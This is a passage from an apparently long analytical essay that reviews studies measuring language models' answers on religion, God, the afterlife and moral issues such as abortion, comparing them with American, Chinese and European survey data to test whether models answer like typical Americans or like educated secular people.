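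America's own position is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's surveys since 2005, and Americans have become much less religious in that time, so the average probably makes them look more traditional than they are today. Patheos' *World Values, Western Values, and the Fate of Religion* describes the United States as a longtime anomaly, a rich country with traditional values, and says it has moved much closer to secular Europe on the 2023 map. If so, the map is becoming a worse test of the two hypotheses, because the populations it is used to distinguish are converging.

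### The Economist's map of 25 models

In 2026, The Economist gave 25 leading models the same survey. On its map, most models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner with the Western democracies, and most were more secular and more self-expressive than the countries there. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces the map and quotes the article at length.

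A model that is more secular than Sweden could still answer like a secular person, because a country's position is an average. Sweden's average combines convinced atheists with churchgoers. A single Swedish atheist who supported abortion rights, distrusted authority and felt no national pride would be well outside the range of countries, and so would a model that consistently gave those answers.

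We should therefore expect a model to fall "beyond" every country if it answers like one secular liberal person, as the educated-secular hypothesis says. That position is much harder to reconcile with the claim that models give the typical American answer. However, it doesn't show which country's secular liberals the models resemble, because secular liberals from Boston, Paris and Stockholm would all fall beyond the countries on the map in the same direction.

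In the article, Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, is an exception to the idea that machines won't profess a faith. It answered that God is extremely important.

The most noticeable exception among the leading models was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It was as self-expressive as the others but more traditional than nearly every country. The blog's author concludes that Grok is "softer on religion". That may be right, and Wingate and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 also stood out for mentioning religion in its advice. But the map alone doesn't support the conclusion, because national pride and respect for authority would move Grok in the same direction. Grok's position also doesn't support the hypothesis that models answer like Americans, because a model more traditional than nearly every country is probably more traditional than Americans too.

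Models from one company can also be far apart. Discussing the same map, the investor Tunguz points out that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. R1 was almost indistinguishable from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model's maker and country are evidently not enough to predict its position on this axis.

### How much do models differ?

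Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found the same pattern in an independent test. They repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with twelve models from America, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Two models refused to answer some of the questions, so the researchers couldn't place them. The other ten are in this table, from most traditional to most secular:

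| Model | Developed in | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −1.72 | 6.05 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | −1.51 | 3.66 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | −1.16 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | −0.60 | 3.38 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.18 | 3.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| Yi-6B | China | 0.53 | 3.28 |
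| Gemma2-2B | United States | 2.11 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 3.77 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 3.96 | 1.81 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the distances in the earlier table, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from the averages of 88 countries instead of from individual answers. The numbers are also imprecise, since just changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units.

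The models favour self-expression much more consistently than they favour secular values. All ten are on the self-expression side. On the traditional–secular axis, four are on the traditional side and two more are within half a unit of zero. The average on this axis is 0.59, slightly secular, but that depends on the two small Qwen models. Without them, the average would be −0.22, slightly traditional.

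GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini have the three most traditional positions in the table, but their answers don't all fit a traditional person. All three rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 ("always justifiable"), which few devout conservatives would do. A liberal believer might, and so might a model with no consistent outlook.

Models also differ in how they treat particular religions. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* tested 20 models on questions about conversion involving 14 religious categories, and every model favoured some religions over others. The pair of religions accounted for 30.2 percent of the variation in the results, the choice of model for 14.8 percent, and the combination of the two for another 21.1 percent. Models therefore disagreed about which religions to favour, not only about how strongly to favour them. This is evidence that models lack a common view of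 religion, but it is little help in judging whether they are more or less religious than Americans, since a model that prefers one faith to another could be either.

### When the questions become more concrete

Survey questions are abstract, and models sometimes evade them. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* replaced them with two-option dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, one dilemma describes a company that may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each option, so that it couldn't avoid the question with a noncommittal answer.

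Three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google already clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner when given ordinary survey questions, and all three moved further into it when given dilemmas. This suggests that their secular positions aren't just a by-product of evasive answers to survey questions. Dilemmas also avoid the difficulty of asking a machine first-person questions.

But supporting elective holidays isn't necessarily a secular choice. A Muslim or Jewish employee whose company closes only at Christmas might welcome the change for religious reasons. A model might choose elective holidays because they seem fair to everyone, which would suggest liberal values more than unbelief.

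In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) asked five larger open models to answer the map's ten questions as people in 234 occupations, from accountants to dancers. Most fields of work fell on the self-expressive side of the map, and many clustered around Protestant Europe. Because the models answered as personas, these results don't directly test either hypothesis.

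Religion and theology was an exception. When the models answered as people who work in that field, their average position was more traditional and was closest to that of the English-speaking countries. This is roughly what one would expect if models start from a more secular position than English-speaking populations do. The comparison is loose, however, because the English-speaking group includes both the United States and less religious countries.

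### A study that found religious models

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, expected models to be secular and found that most were not. They gave 14 models the questionnaire behind Pew Research Center's religious typology, which uses 16 questions on belief, practice and sources of meaning to sort Americans into seven types. Six models were classed as highly religious, five as somewhat religious and three as non-religious. Only one fell into the least religious type, the "Solidly Secular".

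The typology result is the strongest evidence so far that models answer like Americans. Unlike the cultural map, the typology is entirely about religion, and Pew designed it to describe Americans. Eleven of the 14 models scored as at least somewhat religious, roughly as many as there might be among 14 Americans, since 29 percent of Americans have no religion. A group of Swedes or secular graduates would be much less religious.

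One reason to discount this result is that thirteen of the 14 models were open, mostly small ones, and the newest of the 14 date from 2024. Another is that the questionnaire asks about behaviour, such as how often the respondent attends religious services. RWKV-6 was classed among the "Sunday Stalwarts" even though it cannot attend services, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models can only answer such questions hypothetically.

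A second questionnaire in the study, which asked the models to agree or disagree with 133 statements, gave less striking results. One of its scales runs from 0 (religious) to 100 (atheistic). The 12 models with published scores ranged from 34 to 55, and eight were on the religious side of the midpoint. None was clearly atheistic, but a model with no consistent view on religion would also score near 50. Vicuna and Tulu 2 scored near 50 on nearly every scale, although the typology had classed both as "Religion Resisters".

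GPT-4 Turbo, the only commercial model in the study, scored 53 on the same scale, almost exactly neutral. The questionnaire also measures attitudes to particular religions, with lower scores for more favourable attitudes. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 26 for Hinduism and Judaism, 28 for Islam, 41 for Protestantism and 49 for Catholicism. Its answers were much more favourable to America's minority religions than to the country's largest churches, but favoured neither religion nor atheism overall. A secular liberal who cared about religious tolerance might answer like this, as might a model trained to avoid offending minorities.

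Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and found it closest to the Netherlands, where fewer than half of people believe in God. The two results are compatible because most of the questions behind the map aren't about religion. A model can be neutral about religion and still be placed near the Netherlands if it agrees with the Dutch about abortion, authority and national pride.

### Direct answers about God and the afterlife

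Comparing a model's answer to one question with Americans' answers to the same question would be better than using composite scores. Two recent studies allow this, though only for fairly small models. The table's belief figures range from −1 (complete disbelief) to +1 (complete belief).

| Question | Americans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? (1 to 10) | Average 6.7; 39 percent answer 10 | Gemma 3: nearly always 7; Qwen3: mostly 7 or 8 |
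| Do you believe in God? | +0.58 | +0.03 |
| Is there life after death? | +0.61 | −0.73 |

The first row comes from Czolgowski and Iyasele, who used American, Slovak and Chinese personas. Google's Gemma 3 answered 7 for almost every persona, including the Chinese ones, although Chinese respondents average 2.8 and more than half of them answer 1. Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 7 or 8 for most personas from all three countries. If a model gives the same answer for every persona, that answer is probably close to its default.

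If so, the national-American hypothesis fits these two models' answers about God better than the educated-secular one. Both models answer 7, close to the American average of 6.7, while an educated, secular respondent should choose a low number.

It does well only on averages, however. The most common American answer is 10, with a smaller cluster at 1, and the average falls in between, where relatively few people are. Neither model reproduced the peak at 10, and the Polish model Bielik missed it too. When Bielik answered as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about nine times in ten, whereas 37 percent of the real men chose 10. Some models might also give a moderate answer such as 7 to almost any question on a ten-point scale, whether or not it is about God, and Czolgowski and Iyasele asked no other question that would let us check.

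The other two rows come from the unmodified models, also small, in the study by Kim and colleagues. Their average answer on belief in God was neutral, which is well below the American figure but far from a denial. On a separate six-point scale, from not believing in God to knowing that God exists, they averaged 4.6, which leans towards belief.

The models differed from Americans much more clearly on the afterlife, where Americans scored +0.61 and the models −0.73. If the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", those scores would mean that about 80 percent of Americans said yes and that the models had a 14 percent chance of saying yes. This is the sharpest disagreement with the American public on any single question here, and the question isn't about the model's own habits. The result counts against the hypothesis that models answer like Americans in general, but it doesn't show whom they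 resemble instead, because the study has no European figures and no separate figures for graduates.

Prayer is harder to assess because the cultural map has no question about it, and Liu and colleagues report only the overall result of Pew's typology. Even a separate figure for prayer would be of limited use, since a model may say it never prays simply because it is software.

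## Do these answers tell us anything about a model's values?

A language model that says it never prays is giving a correct answer, and a model that had absorbed the values of devout Americans might say the same. A defender of the national-American hypothesis can therefore set aside every secular answer to a first-person question.

Some researchers, including Tao and colleagues, get round this by telling the model that it is human. Nguyen and Ahmad gave all their models the instruction "You are a human being". But the model is then playing a vague character and its answers are no longer strictly its defaults, so choosing better questions is a cleaner solution.

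### Questions that a machine can answer

The question "Is there life after death?" means the same thing whether a person or a program answers it. A model might still decline to hold opinions, but then it should decline on other subjects too. A researcher can check this by asking it to rate religious and non-religious claims on the same scale.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, made this comparison with six models from five families. The claims were religious and scientific beliefs that people in an earlier study, most of them Christian Americans, held without knowing the mechanism behind them. When the models answered as themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 2.10 to 3.38 for the religious beliefs and 5.48 to 6.07 for the scientific ones. Depending on the model, 14 to 77 percent of the religious ratings were a 1 or a 2.

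The fact that the models are software can't explain that gap, since the same models rated both kinds of belief. Professional reserve doesn't explain it well either, because a counsellor who kept faith out of the conversation would refuse to answer or choose the middle of the scale, and these averages are all below the middle. Guan concludes that the models have no general reluctance to doubt religion.

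The people in the earlier study averaged 5.39 for the religious beliefs, but that isn't a fair benchmark, because the study included only people who already held them. The ratings therefore show that the models are doubtful, but not how much more doubtful they are than Americans. It helps a little that Guan also asked how likely various statements were to be true, from 0 to 100. Religious statements about matters such as God and the afterlife started at 27 to 45, and established scientific ones at 77 to 89. The religious scores indicate doubt rather than denial, but a model that gave the typical American answer ought to be above 50 on God, since 78 percent of Americans believe.

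Ratings of this kind don't always measure belief, however. In another of Guan's experiments, the models judged meaningless New Age statements that the prompt attributed either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. All six models, answering as themselves, found the spiritual leader more credible, whereas a model with a simple secular, pro-science outlook should have favored the physicist. When Guan rewrote the same nonsense in the vocabulary of physics, four of the six switched to the physicist. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the words. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how general this is, but it is a reason to ask models directly whether a claim is true rather than who sounds credible.

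Dropping first-person questions removes evidence on both sides, but it weakens the national-American hypothesis more. Its best support so far came from two models that rated the importance of God in their lives 7 out of 10, and from Pew's religious typology, which asks about attendance at services. A machine can't answer either question literally. The remaining evidence is the small models' disbelief in an afterlife, their neutral answers on whether God exists, the low confidence that Guan found, and the secular replies that 21 models gave to everyday requests. This evidence still supports the secular finding, though more convincingly on the afterlife than on God.

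### Different wording, different answer

Even a good question is of little use if the answer changes whenever the researcher rephrases the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much this happens with the ten questions behind the cultural map. They wrote 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each tone, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also ran one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they then calculated:

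noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio is the noise divided by the signal, both measured as standard deviations. If it is above 1, asking a model the question once can't reliably distinguish that model from the average model. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question, or 42 percent. In 14 of those, the noise was more than twice the signal, and in the worst case it was 5.56 times as large.

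The five questions behind the traditional–secular axis differed widely:

| Question | Median ratio | Models above 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities children should learn | 0.00 | 25 |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33 |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42 |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64 |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55 |

Models answered the questions on children and authority most consistently, and those questions have the least to do with religion. Their answers on abortion were the least consistent of all ten questions on the map. A model's position on the axis may therefore be fairly stable even if its answers to questions closer to religion, such as abortion, are not.

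Small changes to a question can matter as much as changes to the instructions. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question as the survey worded it. The God question then had the worst median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they went back to the survey's wording, "How important is God", the ratio fell to 0.95.

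Both the friendly and the combative instructions moved the models, on average, towards secular and self-expressive answers. The combative tone moved them by 0.51 units on the secular axis, nearly as much as the ten models' average lean of 0.59.

These results undermine any claim that one model is more secular than another. They are less damaging to the comparison between models and people, because the ratio divides the noise by the spread among models, and that comparison depends on the gap between groups of people. Suppose the models' average answers about God have a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeats and rewordings together produce 1.2 points of noise. The ratio is 1.2, so the models can't be told apart. But Americans average 6.7 on this question. If secular Europeans averaged 3, the gap would be 3.7 points, about three times the noise, and even one imprecise answer would usually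 fall nearer to the right group.

Averaging over many wordings also helps if the errors are random, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share. For example, if every version lists "very important" first, we can't tell whether a model that picks it favours religion or just the first option.

Forcing models to choose may also reveal little about the answers users see. Nguyen and Ahmad told their models to give only a number or a category, with no reasoning, so a model that would normally answer a question about God with three balanced paragraphs had to pick something. If researchers allow refusals, they lose data where they need it most, because models tend to refuse the most contested questions. Leaving out the models that refuse would produce a sample that looks more opinionated than models in general.

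Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work by Khan and colleagues, who also found unstable answers when they tested five leading models with questionnaires on cultural values.

### Knowing that Americans are religious

A model might give secular answers because it is estimating the typical American answer but underestimates how religious Americans are. This could happen if its training text under-represented churchgoers. The national-American hypothesis would then be partly right, because the error would come from the model's information about Americans.

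To test this, researchers have to ask a model to estimate how a population would answer, instead of asking for its default answer. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked three recent American models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) and a Chinese one (Qwen3.6-Plus) what share of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each option for every question on the cultural map. They compared these estimates with the World Values Survey.

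When the prompt named a country, the models estimated its position fairly accurately, with an average distance from its latest surveyed position of between 0.15 units (Gemini) and 0.24 units (Qwen). For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the study's version of the map. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the average distance rose to between 0.49 and 0.62 units. The United States was not among the five countries the models placed best or the five they placed worst, so its average error was between 0.11 and 0.30 units.

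The three American models placed countries slightly too far towards the traditional end, by about 0.05 units. Only Qwen placed them too far towards the secular end, by 0.07. The direction of these errors matters more here than their size, because if the models gave secular answers because they didn't know how religious people are, their estimates should be too secular as well.

The models also made estimates for "a population of adults", with no country named. For Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the United States was among the three countries whose estimates were closest to this one. For Claude, the closest were Argentina and Uruguay. Germany and the Netherlands were in the study, but neither was among the five closest for any model. These models' estimates for people in general were therefore roughly American or South American, whereas the default answers that Tao and colleagues collected from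 older models were mostly closest to northern Europe. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and built their maps differently, but it suggests that a model's default answer is not its guess about the typical person.

Estimates also seem to be steadier than default answers. Daryani and colleagues cite a test by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which models' estimates hardly changed when the prompt changed, with correlations above 0.96.

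Models are worse at tracking change. In the same study, their estimates best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) gave six models 10,360 pairs of survey results to estimate, each pair covering a country's answers to the same question in two different years. Where opinion had shifted strongly, the models that predicted any change typically predicted half of the actual shift or less. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's estimate of how important religion is to Americans moved in the same direction as the real answers, but not far enough.

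However, outdated information about Americans can't explain secular answers. Americans have become less religious, so a model whose information was several years old would overestimate how religious they are.

Asking a model to invent people is another way to find out what it assumes about them. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models, now well out of date, to write profiles of individuals, and compared the results with American statistics. When the prompts were neutral about race and gave only indirect clues to who the person was, such as a name, GPT-4o-mini made 62 percent of the people Christian and 38 percent unaffiliated. When race-neutral prompts described the person outright, the figures were 78 and 18 percent. In Pew's study, 62 percent of Americans are Christian and 29 percent have no religion, so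 the model's invented people were about as likely as real Americans to be Christian, or more likely.

They differed from Americans in other ways. In both race-neutral versions, all of them were liberals, and at least 86 percent were gay or bisexual. In GPT-4o-mini at least, liberal politics and irreligion don't necessarily go together. A population of liberal Christians fits the model's results on the cultural map, where it was the most traditional of ten models but rated homosexuality as always justifiable.

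The close match on religion may be partly luck. Each figure comes from only 50 profiles, so the 62 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. The model also relied heavily on stereotypes. When the prompt stated a generation, every baby boomer was Christian and every millennial unaffiliated. When the prompt used names typical of White people, 80 percent of the profiles were Jewish. When names were the clue, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made only 6 percent of men Christian, compared with 43 percent of women.

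A model can accurately report what Americans believe without sharing those beliefs, just as a sociologist who never prays can know how many Americans pray every day. If a model estimates Americans' answers well but gives different ones for itself, the national-American hypothesis can't be defended by saying that the model lacks the information to give the typical American answer. Such a result doesn't establish the educated-secular hypothesis, because a model that had learned professional reserve in post-training would also estimate Americans' answers well and give secular ones itself.

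The argument also has a gap, because Daryani and colleagues asked models for estimates, not their own answers, and most studies of default answers used other, older models. Guan's experiments partly fill this gap, since the same six models answered both as themselves and as particular people.

### Playing a believer

Guan gave each model the background and attitudes of real participants in the earlier study and told it to answer as that person. The model first rated its confidence in one of that person's beliefs. Guan then told it that a trusted expert who shared the belief had said either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about the mechanism behind it, and the model rated its confidence again. The table gives the averages for people and the range across the six models.

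| Confidence (1 to 7) | People | Models playing them |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, at the start | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Change after "It's unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Change after "It's a mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific belief, at the start | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Change after "It's unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Change after "It's a mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

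The models that averaged between 2 and 3.4 for religious beliefs when they answered as themselves averaged above 5 when they played believers, so they can give a believer's answer when a prompt calls for one. This doesn't take much skill, since the profile they were given described the person's attitudes.

The models were much less accurate about how believers react when an expert they trust calls the matter a mystery. Real believers lost some confidence, while the models' believers lost hardly any, although the same word lowered their confidence in scientific beliefs by at least a full point. In a check with three of the models, asking for the rating again moved it by 0.13 points at most, so repetition doesn't explain the changes. The models seem to have played believers as people whose faith welcomes mystery, which is a common idea of religion but not how these mostly Christian Americans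 responded.

A survey records one answer at one moment, and this experiment shows how much that can miss. Researchers using models as stand-ins for religious Americans could match the poll figures and still mispredict how those Americans would respond to an argument. The result also means that a good imitation of a devout person isn't evidence that a model shares that person's values. We can't yet say whether the models' own religious doubts are more lifelike, because the models' own ratings started so low that they had little room to fall.

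Language models may be especially bad at imitating religious people. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the answers of groups of people. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than assuming that every option is equally popular scores 0. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Groups defined by religion or ideology were the hardest to predict. Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people disagree. Americans disagree a great deal about the importance of God, so a model can get the national average right and still misjudge how the answers are spread.

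A prompt can also change what a model treats as plausible without describing a religious person. Guan invented a river village and asked models to judge competing explanations of local events, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Spiritual explanations received average ratings between 0 and 7 out of 100. The averages rose to between 26 and 63 when the prompt cast the model as a lifelong villager in a place where people took spirits to exist. A secular default is therefore easy to change, so a test has to control everything the prompt implies about the world, as well as who is answering.

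### A sound version of the test

The same model should answer the same question in several different ways, so that a secular answer can be compared with what the model knows and what it can imitate:

- as itself, with no system prompt, persona or description of the respondent
- as an estimate of how adults in the United States, and in several European countries, would answer
- as an estimate for adults in general, with no country named
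- as a devout American and as a secular one

Only the first of these is a default answer, and the others help explain it. If the default matches the model's estimate for Americans, that supports the national-American hypothesis. If it matches only the estimate for adults in general, the default may be a guess at what most people think. If the default is secular but the model's estimate for Americans is accurate and much more religious, that would rule out ignorance of American beliefs as the explanation.

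The questions should be about what is true or right, and should use the exact wording of a survey given to both Americans and Europeans. Nguyen and Ahmad's trouble with "the role of God" shows why researchers shouldn't try to improve that wording. Researchers should also pair each religious question with a non-religious one on the same scale, as in Guan's comparison with scientific beliefs, to catch models that choose 7 out of 10 for everything or doubt every claim.

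The researcher should keep the question fixed and vary everything else, asking in several tones, reversing the order of the options, and repeating each version many times. The model should first answer freely and then choose from options that include "no view". The report should count refusals as results, because it is informative if a model declines to say whether God exists but readily says whether vaccines work.

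Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding any question whose noise exceeds the differences between models. In their data, this would remove a median of four questions out of ten for each model, and the abortion question would be among the first removed. To choose between the two hypotheses, it would be better to compare the noise with the gap between Americans and secular Europeans, and to set the limit before seeing any answers.

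A follow-up would test whether a model's answer behaves like a belief. After the first rating, the researcher would give the model a reason to change it, then compare its response with that of people who had started from a similar position. Those people would have to include doubters, whom the study behind Guan's experiment left out. The researcher would also need reasons for raising the rating as well as lowering it, so that a model starting near the bottom of the scale had room to move.

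The human answers must also be recent, because Americans have become less religious quickly. The latest American data that Daryani and colleagues used are from 2017, which is too old for judging a model released in 2026.

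## What do models say about abortion, and about whether morality needs religion?

Questions about abortion, divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, or about whether people can be moral without believing in God, call for a judgement, so a model can answer them even though it is software. But some models decline to judge abortion, and the answers of those that do judge it are unusually sensitive to how the question is worded.

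### Twenty models and 19 actions

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares models with people on these matters in detail. The researchers chose ten models from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ten from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Each model rated 19 actions from the World Values Survey on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The actions include abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia, bribery, terrorism and the death penalty. The researchers asked each question 20 times, averaged the ratings, and compared them with those of 2,357 Americans and 2,808 Chinese people.

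Some people give higher numbers than others whatever the question. To remove this difference, the researchers standardised each respondent's ratings using that respondent's own average and standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each person and each model:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + … + a₁₉b₁₉) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + a₁₉²) × √(b₁² + … + b₁₉²))

The a's are the person's standardised ratings and the b's are the model's. The result is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

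This measure ignores how permissive a respondent is overall. Suppose one person rates divorce 7, abortion 5 and bribery 1, and another rates them 10, 7 and 1. The second person is more permissive, but the two people's similarity is exactly 1 because the gaps between their ratings are in the same proportion. Secular Swedes and average Americans may well agree that divorce is easier to justify than abortion but disagree about how acceptable either is. The measure would then have trouble telling them apart, even in a study that included Swedes.

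In a regression on the person's nationality and the model's origin, similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than similarity to Americans. This gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, so a model's country of origin made very little difference.

Language and personas also had small effects. Similarity rose by 0.042 when the language of the questions matched the participant's nationality, and by 0.038 when the prompt told the model it had that nationality. On these 19 questions, telling a model that it was a Chinese national worked slightly better on American models than on Chinese ones.

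On the study's other questionnaire, about moral foundations, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Being closer to Americans on that questionnaire therefore doesn't by itself show that a respondent has an American outlook. The finding still holds, because all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did. But the 19 actions are the better test, because there the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as expected.

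### Which actions make the models look American?

To find which questions produced the resemblance, the researchers removed one question at a time and recalculated the similarities. A question contributed to the gap between Americans and Chinese people if removing it made the gap smaller. With all the questions included, the gap in this analysis was 0.278.

| Question removed | Reduction in the gap | Americans' and models' view, compared with Chinese participants' |
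|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | More justifiable |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | Less justifiable |
| Casual sex | 0.019 | More justifiable |
| Taking benefits illicitly | 0.018 | Less justifiable |
| Abortion | 0.008 | More justifiable |
| Divorce | 0.007 | More justifiable |

Abortion accounts for about 3 percent of the gap, and homosexuality for about 10 percent. The researchers don't report such an effect for euthanasia. The small figure for abortion means that the question does little to make models look more American than Chinese, though models may still have a firm view on it.

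Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although Chinese participants rated it as less justifiable than Americans did. This is hard to explain if models take their values from the country where they are made.

Corporal punishment and benefit fraud have little to do with belief in God. A company that trains an assistant to be harmless and law-abiding would expect it to reject both, whichever country's values it had otherwise learned. Some of the resemblance to Americans may therefore be a side effect of that training.

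### Models that won't judge abortion

Five of the 20 models refused to answer at least one of the 19 questions in all 20 attempts. The researchers give abortion as an example. The five were Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Ernie 4.5 and the small DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers dropped them from the main comparison on the 19 actions, leaving seven American and eight Chinese models.

The refusals probably make little difference to the comparison between Americans and Chinese people. When the prompt gave the models a nationality, only three still refused, and the same questions accounted for the resemblance to Americans. But GPT-4 and the small DeepSeek model are missing from both analyses, so for those two, the claim that all 20 models answer more like Americans is based only on the moral foundations questionnaire.

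The loss is more serious for default answers about abortion. The results describe only models that gave a number, and the most cautious models may lean differently, or not at all. The check with nationalities can't supply the missing answers, because an answer given as "an American national" isn't a default answer.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5 all began to answer when asked to play someone of a particular nationality. GPT-4o also answered the questions behind the cultural map, including the one on abortion, when Nguyen and Ahmad told it that it was a human being. These models seem to have an answer available but to withhold it when they respond as assistants. We would expect this from professional habit, which can explain why a model refuses to answer but not why its numerical answer favours one side.

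Later models are still cautious about contested subjects. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. In a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides 57 percent of the time and gave only a left-leaning answer the other 43 percent.

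### Closer to Americans than to Chinese people

Both hypotheses predict the main result of *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. The study included no Europeans and didn't divide its Americans by religion, education or politics. Suppose, leaving standardisation aside, that Chinese people on average rated homosexuality 2, Americans 6 and Swedes 9, and that a model answered 9. The model's answer would match the Swedish average, but a study of only China and the US would report that the model had American values, because its answer was much closer to the American average than to the Chinese one.

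Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, cover some of the missing countries. They asked one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate 13 of the same 19 actions in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country. They asked each question ten times in each language. Where a country's survey had used several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken it in each. They then compared the model's average ratings with those of the country's population.

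The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries, so its moral judgements are not specifically American. Whatever the language of the question, its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near the range typical of "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. That group includes both the United States and Sweden, and Vicario and colleagues mostly discuss it as a whole, so their results don't show which of the two the model matches better.

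Vicario and colleagues found that in Western countries GPT-4o-mini's answers on these five actions were fairly close to the public's, sometimes more permissive and sometimes less. This counts against the educated-secular hypothesis, at least for this model. A model that answered like a secular liberal should find abortion and euthanasia easier to justify than the average person does in nearly every Western country, in Sweden as well as in America. GPT-4o-mini's answers look more like those of an average Westerner than those of the secular class that Berger described. However, it is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be more permissive.

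Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about how the model differs from populations outside the West. In one passage, they describe it as more restrictive than local populations on these five actions. Elsewhere, they write that Western populations accept such behaviour more readily and that the model's answers cluster around Western levels, which would make it more permissive than most other populations. The second account fits the rest of their argument better.

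Neither hypothesis predicts the model's answers about dishonesty. In almost every language, its answers condemned cheating on taxes, dodging fares, taking bribes and claiming undeserved benefits, and they were much stricter than those of most human populations. This supports the suspicion that questions about benefit fraud helped make models look American for reasons unrelated to American values. The model's answers on political violence were more permissive than people's, and many were near the middle of the scale. This combination of views seems unlikely in a person, whether secular or religious. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets "political violence", which can cover very different acts.

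### Where models fall among American voters

Comparing models with different groups of Americans is a more direct test of the national-American hypothesis. In the same 2026 investigation that produced its cultural map, The Economist gave models questions from the Voter Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate. It adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman to place their answers on an economic and a social scale. The blog Why Evolution Is True quotes the magazine's conclusion: "In American terms, ai models are Democrats." According to the blog, the accompanying chart shows every model much closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's.

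If models reflected Americans as a whole, their answers should have fallen between the two camps. They didn't, which counts against the national-American hypothesis. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) likewise found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American. But The Economist compared models only with American voters, so its results can't show whether models also answer like liberal Europeans. They also can't show whether models answer like secular people, because Democrats aren't necessarily secular.

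DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok were partial exceptions. DeepSeek was the only socially conservative model, and every other model favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok was more centrist than the rest on economic questions but just as liberal on social ones, even though it was among the most traditional of all countries and models on the cultural map.

### Liberal on abortion, traditional on the map

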